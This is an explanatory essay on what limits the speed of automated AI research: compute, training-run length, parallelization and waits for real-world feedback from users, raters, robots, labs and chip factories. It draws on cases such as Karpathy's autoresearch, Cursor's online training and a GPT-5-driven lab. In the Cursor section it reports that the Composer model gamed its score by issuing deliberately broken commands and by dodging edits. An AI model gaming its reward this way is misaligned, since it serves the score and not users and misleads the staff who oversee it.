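where *B* is the batch size, *M* is the number of updates that even an unlimited batch would need, and *K* is a "critical" batch size that depends on the task. If the number of chips grows with the batch, each update takes about as long as before. The length of the run then has the same form as the length of a round, with one part that shrinks as chips are added and one that does not.

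If *M* is the minimum number of updates a run needs at any batch size, a run with a batch of the critical size, *K*, needs 2*M* updates. Doubling the chips and the batch cuts that to 1.5*M*, so the run finishes 1.33 times as fast but uses 50 per cent more computation. No number of chips can make it more than twice as fast. The critical size tends to rise as a model improves during training, which is one reason the largest runs can use tens of thousands of chips while small ones cannot.

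The team can also keep the batch size the same and split each update among more chips, so that several chips share one copy of the model. But the chips have to exchange results before the next update can start, and the time this takes doesn't fall as fast as each chip's share of the arithmetic. Asterisk notes that chips spend less of their time calculating as more of them work together.

A single slow part of a training run can also hold up the rest. *Athanor* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents run experiments on post-training, the further training that turns a basic language model into a useful one. Part of this is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and learns from their scores. Each update had to wait for the longest answer in its batch, which left GPUs almost idle for 155 of the project's 3,315 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one GPU for one hour). Extra GPUs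 would have done little to shorten the wait, because a language model writes an answer one small piece at a time, and each piece depends on those before it.

### Bigger runs instead of shorter ones

Gustafson turned his observation that larger machines get larger problems into a law of his own. Let *w* be the fraction of time that the larger machine spends on work it cannot divide. In the time the job takes, *N* processors then do

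w + (1 − w)N

times as much work as one processor could. For his own machine, the formula gives speed-ups close to those he reported. The expression has no ceiling because it holds the time fixed and lets the work grow. If machine learning follows the same pattern, the length of training runs should stay about the same as computing power increases.

Frontier training runs have become longer as computing power has grown. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. It separately estimates that the length of those runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year, which means it doubles about every two years. Across notable models of all kinds since 2010, Epoch AI found that training time grew more slowly, at 1.2-fold a year.

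OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 chips for seven days, according to a post by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that Willison (2026) reproduces. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumes 40,000 to 100,000 much faster chips and a final run of 90 to 165 days, 13 to 24 times as long as GPT-2's.

More computing power shortens a training run if the size of the run stays the same. Karpathy reported in January 2026 that he could train a model slightly better than GPT-2 in 3.04 hours on eight chips. That is 55 times as fast as GPT-2's training in 2019, equivalent to a doubling of speed about every 15 months, though part of the gain came from better training methods. Developers have mostly used their growing resources to train larger models rather than to train models like GPT-2 in an afternoon.

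Competition limits how long a run can usefully last. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, argue that a developer who trains for too long will lose to one who starts later with better hardware and algorithms. A simple version of the argument supposes that a model has to be ready by a fixed date, and that the hardware and methods available at the start of a run improve at a rate *g* per year. A run of *L* years must start *L* years before the date, so the training it accomplishes is proportional to

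L × e^(−gL),

which is greatest when L = 1/g. Sevilla and colleagues put the limit at 14 to 15 months. Epoch AI later put it at about nine months and expected frontier runs to reach it around 2027.

The best length for a training run depends on how fast hardware and methods are improving, not on their current level. If hardware keeps doubling on schedule, the best length therefore stays the same. Developers gain from shorter runs only when progress speeds up.

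They may also be in a hurry for other reasons. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used less computation for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's because a larger run would have taken longer and OpenAI was under market pressure. Meanwhile, OpenAI's total spending on computing for research and development, which covered much more than final runs, was rising from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

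### Where the research computing goes

The final training run produces the released model. Before it, developers run experiments at various scales, generate artificial training data and train models that they never release. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared these costs at three companies.

| Company | Period | Spending on R&D computing | Share spent on final runs |
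|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | H2 2024 to H1 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

About 90 per cent of OpenAI's spending thus went to work other than final runs. Epoch AI's figure for total spending is rough. It comes from documents shown to investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but the research cost was spread over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion. Counting only $1 billion would raise the share spent on final runs from about 10 to about 12 per cent, so most of the spending would still have gone to other work.

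These are shares of spending, and the shares of computing operations probably differ. Denain and Wu point out that experiments use chips less fully than final runs do, because of failed jobs, debugging and idle time between runs. Even so, a large part of a developer's computing power goes to separate experiments, which are easy to run side by side. When computing power doubles, the number or size of the experiments can double without any of them finishing sooner.

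A developer then has to choose between many short experiments and a few long ones. *Auto-Research Arena* tried four ways of dividing 20 GPU-hours in a search for the smallest language model that could predict text to a set standard. The standard was less than 2.0 bits per byte, a measure of prediction error on which lower is better. *Auto-Research Arena* (2026) reports these results:

| Training time per candidate | Candidates | Parameters of the chosen model | Bits per byte |
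|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 60 | 123,272 | 1.99 |
| 40 minutes | 30 | 3.2 million | 1.20 |
| 80 minutes | 15 | 11.5 million | 1.06 |
| 100 minutes | 12 | 7.9 million | 1.15 |

The short experiments found by far the smallest model that met the standard, and the longer ones found larger models that predicted much better. According to the paper, the searches differed in several ways at once and do not establish the best division. Still, they show what a developer gives up with either choice. Chips five times as fast would ease this tradeoff, because 60 candidates could each get the equivalent of 100 minutes of training on current chips within the same 20 GPU-hours.

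### A loop inside a computer

In March 2026 Karpathy released autoresearch, a small program that comes close to an improvement loop with no waiting steps. An AI agent changes the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, and measures its bits per byte on text not used in training. If the result is better, the agent keeps the change, and otherwise it goes back to the previous version. The loop doesn't need a person to approve changes or a user to try the model.

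One GPU can run about 12 five-minute experiments an hour, or roughly 100 overnight, according to the newsletter *The Dawn of Autonomous ML*. Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, reports that Karpathy's agent ran 700 in two days. That is 14.6 an hour, more than one GPU could complete if each took the full five minutes. Perhaps some experiments crashed early, several ran at once, or the "two days" were nearer two and a half, since 700 experiments take 58 hours at 12 an hour.

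Of the 700 changes, 20 helped, or one in 35. At 12 changes an hour, that is a useful change about every three hours. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model, and its training time fell by 11 per cent, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. The software company Apidog describes a further round that cut it to 1.65 hours. Tobias Lütke, the head of the online-shopping company Shopify, reported a 19 per cent improvement in a model of his own after 37 experiments overnight. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, counts the autoresearch results as anecdotes, which seems right for a handful of self-reported successes.

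Under this loop's present rules, a GPU twice as fast would still run 12 experiments an hour, but each would get twice as much training done in its five minutes. This fixed time limit produces Gustafson's pattern. Karpathy could instead cut the limit to two and a half minutes. The loop would then run 24 experiments an hour with the same amount of training in each, provided that starting each experiment and thinking of the next change also took half as long. In that case, doubling the hardware's speed would double the loop's speed, as the old argument requires.

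Buying more GPUs of the same speed has a different effect, because autoresearch tries changes one after another and uses earlier results to choose later ones. With 700 GPUs, it could try 700 changes in five minutes, but they would not be the same 700 it would have tried in sequence. According to Kahn, Karpathy said the next version should be "asynchronously massively collaborative", with many agents working like a community of researchers instead of a single PhD student.

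The loop is also incomplete. Kahn points out that the agent improves a much smaller model, not itself, so it is no better at research after 700 experiments than it was at the start. Only the training code carries over. Karpathy claims that a swarm of agents can improve anything in the same way if it is "reasonably efficient to evaluate", which excludes, for example, a spam filter that has to be tested on real users for a week.

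*Athanor* shows a larger loop of this kind in which chips were clearly the bottleneck. Experiments occupied the GPUs for 93 per cent of the available hours, and the GPUs sat idle waiting for an agent's next instruction less than 1 per cent of the time. The agents spent most of their time waiting for results. Faster GPUs would therefore have sped up most of the project, while faster-thinking agents would have made almost no difference. In Yudkowsky's picture of Intel, by contrast, engineers with computers a hundred times better would have gained very little.

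### More researchers at once

If AI systems take over research, a developer can get more researchers by running more copies. A second shoe factory identical to the first doubles output, but a second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that most models of automated research leave out this difference. These models include diminishing returns to extra researchers, but they still assume that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast.

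Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, objects that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. He therefore adds a second input, which he calls parallelization technology. The effective research effort is the smaller of *R*, the raw effort available, and *P*, the most effort that present tools can divide up, coordinate and recombine. For example, an accurate simulator of the factory would raise *P* because engineers could test many changes at once.

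He gives two reasons why *P* is finite in AI research. First, experiments have serial depth, meaning that some of their computations can't start until earlier ones finish. Extra computing power lets a developer run more streams of experiments at once, but shortening any one stream takes a technical advance such as faster-running chips. Second, researchers need to coordinate. A million of them are useful only if they make different plans, learn from one another's results and combine what they find.

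More computing power would not make it possible to try every model at once. Even if each parameter of a ten-trillion-parameter model could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of ten trillion possible models, far too many even to store.

What happens after automation then depends on how fast *P* grows:

- If *P* grows at least as fast as *R*, the usual models hold, and whatever explosion they predict still happens.
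- If *P* grows more slowly than *R* but faster than the technology that the research is improving, an explosion still happens but takes longer.
- If *P* grows only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but progress does not keep accelerating.

Trammell does not claim to know which of these is right. He thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held back technology more than any difficulty in using them. AI researchers may also be much easier to coordinate than people, since copies start with the same knowledge and can share their records directly. But he expects that to produce one large jump in *P*, after which *P* must keep growing like everything else. To measure *P*, he suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time and seeing when new members mostly duplicate work. Until somebody runs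 that experiment, his argument is a good reason to distrust forecasts that leave out *P*, but it does not provide an alternative forecast.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* attributes the limit on speed to the small decisions within a task that an AI's existing knowledge does not cover. The paper calls the fraction of such decisions ν and treats it like the share of work in Amdahl's law that cannot be done in parallel. If a tenth of the decisions are new and must be made one after another, even a million copies of the AI can finish the task at most ten times as fast as one. Giving the copies more work, as in Gustafson's law, produces more applications of existing knowledge but does not speed up the search for anything new.

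The paper's simulations cannot confirm this, because they start from the same assumptions. In the paper's model, a person makes the new decisions, and the model does not cover fully autonomous AI. According to the paper, the framework is most likely to fail if an AI learns while working, which could make ν fall during a task. The paper therefore explains why copies cannot replace a sequence of insights where one exists, but it does not show how long these sequences are in AI research.

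### Fixed hardware and months of retraining

Trammell considers what happens when the number of AI researchers grows very quickly. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson suppose that hardware stops growing when AI systems can do all AI research, and ask whether software progress alone could keep accelerating. The two obstacles they consider are a shortage of computing power for experiments and the months it takes to train each new model.

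Past software progress happened while computing power was growing fast, so the extra experiments may have driven it. Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. They estimate that software efficiency doubles about every six months, which would let the same chips run more experiments each year. Small experiments can also stand in for large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. Many AI systems working as researchers could also catch mistakes before an experiment starts, choose experiments better and stop them as soon as the answer is clear.

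Autoresearch gives this reply some support, since changes found on one model also helped a larger one. But the larger model was still small by present standards, so the evidence does not extend to frontier models. Cunningham and colleagues also list computing power for experiments as a possible bottleneck, which would limit progress if more capable AI researchers still needed as many experiments.

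Because of this obstacle, Eth and Davidson lower their estimate of how many times the capacity of AI software doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles. Progress accelerates if this number is above one and slows down if it is below one. Their best guess was between 1 and 4, which they reduce to between 0.5 and 2 for fixed hardware. They still consider an acceleration "decently likely", but the reduced range also includes values at which progress slows down.

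They respond to the second obstacle by arguing that developers may be able to improve a system without retraining it, for example by giving it better tools or a short period of further training. If retraining remains necessary, it could get faster. Suppose a run takes two months and better algorithms make training 30 times as efficient. Developers could use a factor of three to shorten the run to about 20 days and the remaining factor of ten to train a larger model.

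At that split, each doubling of efficiency shortens the run by about a fifth. A 30-fold gain takes almost five doublings, or nearly two and a half years if efficiency doubles every six months, so the runs would shrink quickly only after research had sped up a great deal.

Frontier runs have been getting longer, but Forethought argues that developers in an acceleration would have a strong reason to finish early, since a model that took months to train would be out of date by the time it was finished. The formula L = 1/g also implies shorter runs. If hardware and methods improved ten times as fast as they do now, the best length of a run would fall from nine months to under one.

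Whether developers could shorten their runs that much depends on where the efficiency comes from. A method that needs fewer updates shortens the run. A method that needs fewer operations per update also helps, until the chips spend most of each update exchanging results. After that, only faster connections between chips or fewer updates will shorten the run further.

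## How long feedback from the outside world takes

However fast training becomes, a team still needs evidence that the new version works. When that evidence has to come from people or physical objects, the wait depends on how many observations the team needs and how long each one takes.

A sampling wait is the time it takes to collect enough observations. A company that needs 10,000 reactions to a new spam filter waits ten days if 1,000 users respond each day, or one day if 10,000 do. Adding users, robots or laboratory benches shortens this wait, much as adding chips shortens a calculation that splits into independent parts.

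A horizon wait lasts until the outcome happens. To find out how many new customers still use a product after 30 days, a company has to wait 30 days, and having more customers doesn't shorten the wait. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, gives an extreme example in which an AI might need to wait 60 years to learn which medicines slow ageing.

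Many tests involve both kinds of wait. If a test needs *n* observations, *r* of them start each day, and each takes *H* days to show its result, the last result comes in after

W = n/r + H

days. Adding users raises *r*, but *W* never falls below *H*. Faster computers change neither part.

### Why small improvements take longer to confirm

Suppose users accept 30 per cent of the suggestions that a program makes, and a new version would raise that to 31 per cent. The company gives the old version to one group of users and the new version to another, which software firms call an A/B test. Two groups with the same version would also differ a little by chance, so the groups have to be large enough for a one-point difference to stand out. A common rule for the number of users in each group is

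n = 16p(1 − p)/d²,

where *p* is the starting rate and *d* is the difference to detect. Here that gives 16 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.01², or 33,600 users per group. If 5,000 users a day join each group, the test takes about a week.

The 16 comes from two conventions. Experimenters usually accept a 5 per cent risk of seeing an effect where there is none, and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. To meet both, the true difference has to be about 2.8 times the standard deviation of the measured difference, which is √(2p(1 − p)/n). Solving for *n* gives a coefficient of 2 × 2.8², or about 15.7, which people round up to 16.

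Because the rule squares *d*, an improvement half as large takes four times as long to confirm.

| Improvement to detect | Users per group | Wait at 5,000 a day per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 33,600 | 6.7 days |
| 0.5 points | 134,400 | 27 days |
| 0.25 points | 537,600 | 3.5 months |
| 0.1 points | 3.36 million | 22 months |

Once a product's obvious faults have been fixed, later improvements tend to be smaller, and smaller improvements take longer to detect. The spam filter needs eight days of computing and a two-day trial. If the trial's length depends only on how many samples it needs, an improvement half as large requires four times as many samples, so the trial takes eight days. Waiting then takes up half of a 16-day round, and the maximum speedup from faster hardware falls from a factor of five to a factor of two.

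The company could keep its trial at two days by quadrupling the number of users each time the improvements halve in size, but it would eventually run out of users. Detecting a rise from 30 per cent to 30.01 per cent takes 672 million users across the two groups.

By the same rule, an improvement twice as large takes a quarter of the time to confirm, so researchers who choose better changes wait less and gain more from each round. This strengthens the case for fast progress in *AI 2027*, which relies on AI systems choosing much better experiments. But better changes don't shorten horizon waits. If the company in the example measured 30-day retention instead of acceptance, with the same rates and the same users, the test would take 36.7 days. Ten times as many users would cut that to 30.7 days, and a hundred times as many to just over 30.

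### Human ratings and expert review

Developers of language models often pay people to compare two answers and pick the better one, or to check whether an answer is correct. This feedback takes at least as long as a person needs to read and judge the answers. The rest of the time is spent collecting enough judgments, and more raters can shorten it.

Suppose a developer wants to detect whether people prefer a new model's answers 52 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no improvement. The test compares one group of judgements with a fixed 50 per cent, so the 16 in the rule becomes 8, and the developer needs about 5,000 comparisons. At five minutes each, 50 raters would finish in a little over eight hours. If the answers are mathematical proofs or legal briefs that take an expert two hours to compare, 50 experts would need five working weeks. With 500 experts it would take half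 a week, if that many were available.

In some fields, experts are in short supply. Peter McIntyre, who runs Trajectory Labs, told Transformer that human expertise severely limits how fast his company can build practice environments in which AI models learn by trial and error. One of its projects trains models to resist hidden malicious instructions, and the tasks have to come from skilled red teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. The number available to hire is limited, and McIntyre warned that rushing the work produces "slop". More money can immediately move such experts from one company to another, but training new ones takes years, so a sampling wait can become a horizon wait once the supply of people runs out.

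The same article reports a disagreement over how much this matters. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, argues that much of the knowledge AI research needs exists only in people's heads or in studies that nobody has run yet. He suspects that even if every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, AI developers would need months of recordings to begin, and their first attempt to learn from them would fail. Tom Davidson of Forethought expects AI systems to learn from far fewer examples, as people do. A teenager, for instance, learns to drive in about 20 hours. Davidson also trusts the market to solve the problem, because AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data.

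Davidson's argument is strongest for sampling waits in training, since a system that learns from a tenth as many examples needs a tenth as many expert hours. Faster learning doesn't reduce the number of observations needed in an A/B test, because that number depends on how much users' outcomes vary by chance. It also doesn't help when the examples don't exist yet. The article raises the question of how anyone could train an AI to run a company successfully for decades, and most of that wait would be a horizon wait.

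### Users of a deployed product

The developer of a product with many users can get feedback without paying anyone to give it, by recording whether users accept a suggestion, keep an edit or complain during normal use. Getting this feedback takes at least as long as a user takes to react. A larger audience shortens the time needed to collect enough responses, and better software shortens the delays in releasing versions and collecting data.

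Cursor, a program for writing code with AI, has built one of the fastest documented loops of this kind. Its Tab model predicts what a programmer will do next and shows a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how the company trains the model on these reactions. In a simplified version of the method, the model receives 0.75 points for an accepted suggestion, loses 0.25 for a rejected one, and gets nothing if it stays silent. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, a suggestion earns on average

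0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when the chance is above 25 per cent.

This kind of training adjusts a model based on the model's own choices. Data collected before an update comes from the previous version, so Cursor releases each new version to users and collects fresh reactions before updating again. The updates must therefore happen one after another, and extra computers cannot start later ones early. Jain writes that releasing a version and collecting the data for the next update took 1.5 to 2 hours, and that most other providers release a new model to users only every few months.

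Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, or about 4,600 a second. If every request counted as an independent observation, the one-point test that took a week at 5,000 users a day would take about 15 seconds. A test would actually take longer, because many requests lead to no visible suggestion and a hundred reactions from one programmer provide less information than one reaction from each of a hundred programmers. But even if only one request in a hundred counted, the test would take under half an hour. For a product this widely used, the number of users is hardly a constraint on detecting a one-point change.

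The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate, so users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and saw far fewer that they didn't want. Jain does not give the number of rounds or the time spent on training, so the share of time spent waiting is unknown.

We know enough about Cursor's larger model, Composer, which carries out whole coding tasks, to make a rough estimate. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 company post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a round of about five hours. In each round, Cursor collects billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that language models read and write) from users' sessions, turns users' responses into scores, adjusts the model, runs automatic tests to check that nothing has become much worse, and releases the result.

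Users typically respond within an hour of a suggested edit. If that hour is the only time spent waiting for people, it takes up 20 per cent of the five-hour loop, and unlimited computing power could make the loop at most five times as fast. If collecting enough responses takes two hours, waiting takes up 40 per cent of the loop and the limit is 2.5 times. In both cases, most of the loop may well be compute-bound, even though it relies on human feedback.

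In an A/B test, users kept 2.28 per cent more of the model's edits and sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies. Jackson and colleagues do not report how many rounds these gains took. If they took a week of five-hour rounds, 33 in all, the average round raised the share of kept edits by less than 0.1 per cent. If users kept 70 per cent of edits to begin with, confirming the gain from a single round would take about 14 million edits in each group.

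With a loop this fast, Cursor can hardly prove that each version is better than the last. Its automatic tests look for significant damage, which is much easier to detect than a tiny improvement, and the company relies on many small adjustments adding up. As a result, the model may be improving its score without serving users any better. For example, Composer learned to issue deliberately broken commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, because the company had been discarding cases with broken commands instead of penalising them. It also learned to avoid risky edits by asking the user questions. Staff noticed that the model was editing less and less, and changed the scoring. The five-hour rounds therefore depend on people who find and fix such problems, and the published round length does not include their work.

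Jackson and colleagues also expect the horizon wait to get longer as coding systems become more capable. When systems take on bigger tasks in the background, users may return only every few hours or less often. If the response takes eight hours and the rest of the round still takes four, the round grows to 12 hours, and waiting takes up two-thirds of it. Each response would be more informative, because the user would be judging a finished piece of work instead of a single edit, so the company might need fewer responses.

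### Robots

Finding out whether a robot has succeeded at a real-world task takes at least as long as the attempt. Someone or something must also judge the result and put the objects back for the next attempt. More robots, faster movements and automatic resets all shorten the total time.

Human demonstrations get a robot started quickly but leave it unreliable. *π*0.6* (2025), the robotics company Physical Intelligence's account of how its robots learn from practice, explains why. A robot that copies people makes small mistakes, and each mistake puts it in a situation slightly unlike those in its training data, where it is more likely to make a larger one. To learn how to recover, it needs experience of its own mistakes.

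*π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind that account, tests a method with three steps in each round. First, the robots attempt the task, and a person sometimes takes over by remote control to correct them. A second model then learns to predict how close each attempt is to success, and its predictions show which movements helped. Finally, the robot's own model trains on all the attempts so far, with labels marking the good movements. The paper follows two tasks over two rounds each.

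| Task | Attempts per round | Robots | Time limit per attempt | Longest time per robot | Gain after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300 | 4 | 200 seconds | 4.2 hours | 50% more successes per hour |
| Assembling boxes | 960 | 3 | 600 seconds | 53 hours | Twice as many successes per hour |

The times per robot are estimates that assume every attempt ran to the time limit for success and leave out resets, repairs and breaks. Amin and colleagues don't say how long training or a whole round took. If training took a day, waiting would take up about 15 per cent of a round for the clothes and 69 per cent for the boxes. The share of a loop spent waiting can therefore depend heavily on the task, even with the same robots and learning method.

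With 40 robots, the 300 folding attempts would take at most 25 minutes. With 300 robots they would take 200 seconds, and adding more robots would not shorten that. Unlike most horizon waits, this one can shrink as the loop improves, since a robot that folds faster also practises faster. People could still delay the loop, because they judged every attempt against several standards and reset the scene. The paper lists both tasks as work to automate.

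The slow supply of data also affected the choice of learning method. Cursor can release a new model for every update because collecting user reactions takes almost no effort. Amin and colleagues could not practically collect new robot data every few training steps, so they used a method that keeps learning from old data, including failed attempts and human demonstrations. A standard method that works best with fresh data did much worse when trained on the same data.

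After the first round of box assembly, a larger share of attempts succeeded, but the robots finished fewer boxes per hour. Hourly output rose above its starting level only after the second round. A team that judged the method by output after one round would have drawn the wrong conclusion and needed another 960 attempts to discover the mistake.

Reliability takes even longer to prove than speed. If a robot completes *n* attempts without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that its true failure rate is below 3/*n*. Showing that fewer than one attempt in a thousand fails therefore takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure. Four robots that needed 200 seconds per attempt would take about 42 hours. Showing that fewer than one in ten thousand fails would take them ten times as long, more than 17 days, and any failure along the way would mean more attempts.

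Self-driving cars have run into a similar difficulty, with the added problem that failures can kill people. Transformer cites a case study by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that compares them with AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve through repeated practice, but they have taken decades because safety and practical constraints limit how much each version can learn before the next.

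A large fleet of robots would shorten the wait for samples. Physical Intelligence expects that robots in everyday use could become a major source of training data, perhaps the largest. Its robots have made espresso from 5:30 a.m. to 11:30 p.m. and assembled boxes for a chocolate factory. If customers pay for robots that work all day, collecting the data costs the developer little. But the robots must first be useful enough to sell, and the fleet can grow only as fast as factories can build them.

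### Laboratories

In a laboratory, the minimum time for an experiment depends on the chemistry or biology. A faster computer doesn't make cells divide or reactions run any faster. Robots can shorten the other steps by preparing more samples at once and working through the night.

In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's language model GPT-5 to an automated laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. They wanted to reduce the cost of making proteins in a mixture of cell parts instead of in living cells. GPT-5 chose the ingredients and amounts, robots mixed and incubated the samples, and GPT-5 used the results to plan the next batch.

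The project completed six rounds in six months. The cost of the test protein fell to $422 per gram, 40 per cent below the $698 calculated from an earlier team's published results, and the yield was 27 per cent higher. The paper reports that the robots tested 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), also reports six rounds, but gives more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates.

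Each reaction was meant to incubate for 20 hours, less than 3 per cent of the average round, which lasted a month. If incubation had been the only wait, six rounds would have taken five days. Robots also had to prepare up to 146 plates in a round, and samples sometimes stayed in the incubator longer than planned when the laboratory was busy. People prepared and loaded the chemicals, bought new ones that GPT-5 specified, and found out why some solutions were clogging or separating.

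Smith and colleagues do not report how long GPT-5 spent on analysis and planning. Even if this work took a full day per round, waiting for the laboratory would have taken about 97 per cent of the time, and an infinitely fast computer would have sped up the project by only 3 or 4 per cent. In this respect, the project is much more like the spam filter with a week-long trial than like Composer.

Better laboratory work, unlike faster computers, shortened these waits considerably. According to OpenAI, once GPT-5 had a computer, web access and relevant papers, the project took three rounds over two months to reach its record. That is about 20 days per round. If those were the last three of the six rounds, the first three averaged about 40 days.

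The staff also made each measurement more informative. In early tests, results from identical samples varied by more than 40 per cent. GPT-5 had identified the problem in its notes, and after the staff changed the chemicals, the typical variation fell to 17 per cent. The required number of samples depends on the square of the variation, so four samples at 17 per cent provide as much information as about 22 at 40 per cent.

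People also contributed to the gains. Halfway through, they switched to a different piece of DNA and improved how they prepared the cell parts, just before one of the largest jumps in performance. The 40 per cent therefore reflects the contributions of the whole team and its equipment. The case shows how fast a laboratory can return experimental results to an AI system, but those results did not make the system a better scientist. GPT-5 was the same model throughout, and only the data, tools and recipes carried over from one round to the next.

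Cell-free reactions are also among the quicker experiments in biology, since a researcher can often measure the result the same day. A loop that had to wait for a crop to ripen would complete one or two rounds a year in most climates. More fields would let it test more varieties each season, but the crop would not ripen any sooner.

### New chips and data centres

The old argument for a runaway loop was about computers that design better computers, so each round takes at least as long as making a new chip in a factory. By rough industry figures, making an advanced chip from a finished design takes three to five months, because each wafer goes through more than a thousand steps to build up its layers. Packaging and testing take another month or two. Engineers then spend several months looking for faults and adjusting the process before the factory produces chips in large numbers. The whole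 process takes about a year, and a serious fault can add several months because the corrected design has to go through the factory again.

Adding production lines doesn't shorten most of the wait for a new chip. A second line doubles the number of chips, but the first chip still takes months. Manufacturers can save some weeks by moving an urgent batch to the front of every queue, and better simulation can catch faults before production, but neither shortens the individual steps.

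Suppose designing a chip takes two years and getting it into volume production takes one. If AI systems cut the design time to zero, each round would take one year instead of three, so the loop could run at most three times as fast.

The new chips also have to be housed in a data centre. A large one commonly takes one to three years to build, and connecting it to the electricity grid can take longer. Companies shorten the wait by using existing buildings, generating their own power, or starting construction before the chips are ready. A new chip factory usually takes several years to build and equip, but a better chip design needs one only if it requires a new manufacturing process or more capacity than existing factories have.

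A loop that improves software avoids nearly all of this delay. The developer can copy a better training method to all its computers within hours, but a better chip design doesn't improve the chips already installed. This limit matters less when computing capacity grows quickly. If capacity grows by a factor of 2.6 a year, as Epoch AI recently estimated, machines added in the past year make up about 62 per cent of the total, so a new design could spread quickly once production is under way. If capacity grew by a factor of only 1.4 a year, the share would be 29 per cent.

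Mistakes also take less time to correct in software. Cursor can withdraw a bad model and try again the same day, and Karpathy's autoresearch discards a failed change after five minutes. A chip designer who finds a fault in the finished product may lose months.

Software has historically improved faster than hardware. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that hardware improvements have raised computing power per dollar about 1.5 times a year, while better algorithms have reduced the computation needed for a given result about threefold a year. At those rates, computing power per dollar doubles in about 20 months, and the computation needed halves in under eight. This difference is what one would expect if a software team could try hundreds of ideas in the time that a chip takes to come back from the factory. It doesn't prove that shorter rounds of feedback cause faster progress, because the two fields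 also differ in their staff, their spending and how much room they have left to improve.

Chip companies work on several generations at once, so they can release a new chip every year or two even if each one takes three years to develop. But by the time engineers see how a chip performs in real use, they have usually finished much of the design of its successor, so they can't apply many of the lessons until the generation after that.

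## Getting more improvement from each round of feedback

A loop that has to wait can still speed up if each round achieves more. Write *G* for the gain per round, meaning how much better the system is after it. Then

rate of progress = G / (C/s + W).

For the spam filter, *G* could be the drop in junk mail that reaches users. The wait limits the number of rounds in a year but not *G*. Once waiting takes up almost the whole round, doubling the computing power doubles the rate of progress only if the team can use the extra power to double the gain per round.

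When a round takes eight days of computing and two of waiting, faster computing can make rounds at most five times as frequent, so any further speed-up has to come from *G*.

### Trying more candidates

The simplest way to raise *G* with extra computers is to test many changes at once and keep the best. How much this helps depends on how much the changes differ in value. Suppose their values follow a bell curve centred on zero, so that half of all changes make the filter worse. A team that tests one change, and keeps it only if it helps, then gains 0.40 standard deviations per round on average. (The standard deviation measures how widely the candidates are spread.)

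| Candidates per round | Expected gain, in standard deviations | Added by the last tenfold increase | Gain compared with one candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | – | 1 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.14 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.97 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.73 | 8.1 |

Each tenfold increase in computing power adds less than the one before. Doubling the gain from 100 candidates would take about two million.

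Even so, extra candidates can take the loop past its fivefold ceiling. With hardware 1,000 times as fast, the company could train 50 candidates in 0.4 days and test them all on users during the same two days. The best of 50 gives a gain of 2.25 standard deviations, which is 5.6 times the gain from a single candidate. Each round would take 2.4 days instead of ten, so rounds would come 4.2 times as often. Together, these changes would make progress about 23 times as fast, still far less than the 1,000-fold increase in hardware speed.

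This calculation assumes that the trials measure every candidate exactly, which inflates the estimated improvement. With noisy measurements, the company would sometimes pick a candidate that scored well by luck. The candidates also have to differ from one another. If they all come from copies of one AI system, they may be so similar that the best of 50 is hardly better than the best of five.

However, the bell curve could be too pessimistic, because in some fields a few ideas are worth far more than the rest. If the chance that a change is at least *x* times as good falls as 1/x², the expected best of *N* candidates grows roughly as √N, so every tenfold increase in candidates about triples the gain. Karpathy's autoresearch found 20 useful changes among 700, but that count doesn't show how much the useful changes differed in value.

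### Choosing better experiments

Good judgement can replace many trials. A researcher whose first pick from the bell curve was as good as the best of 1,000 would save 999 training runs. The very large speed-ups in *AI 2027* rely on AI systems acquiring this judgement, which AI researchers call research taste.

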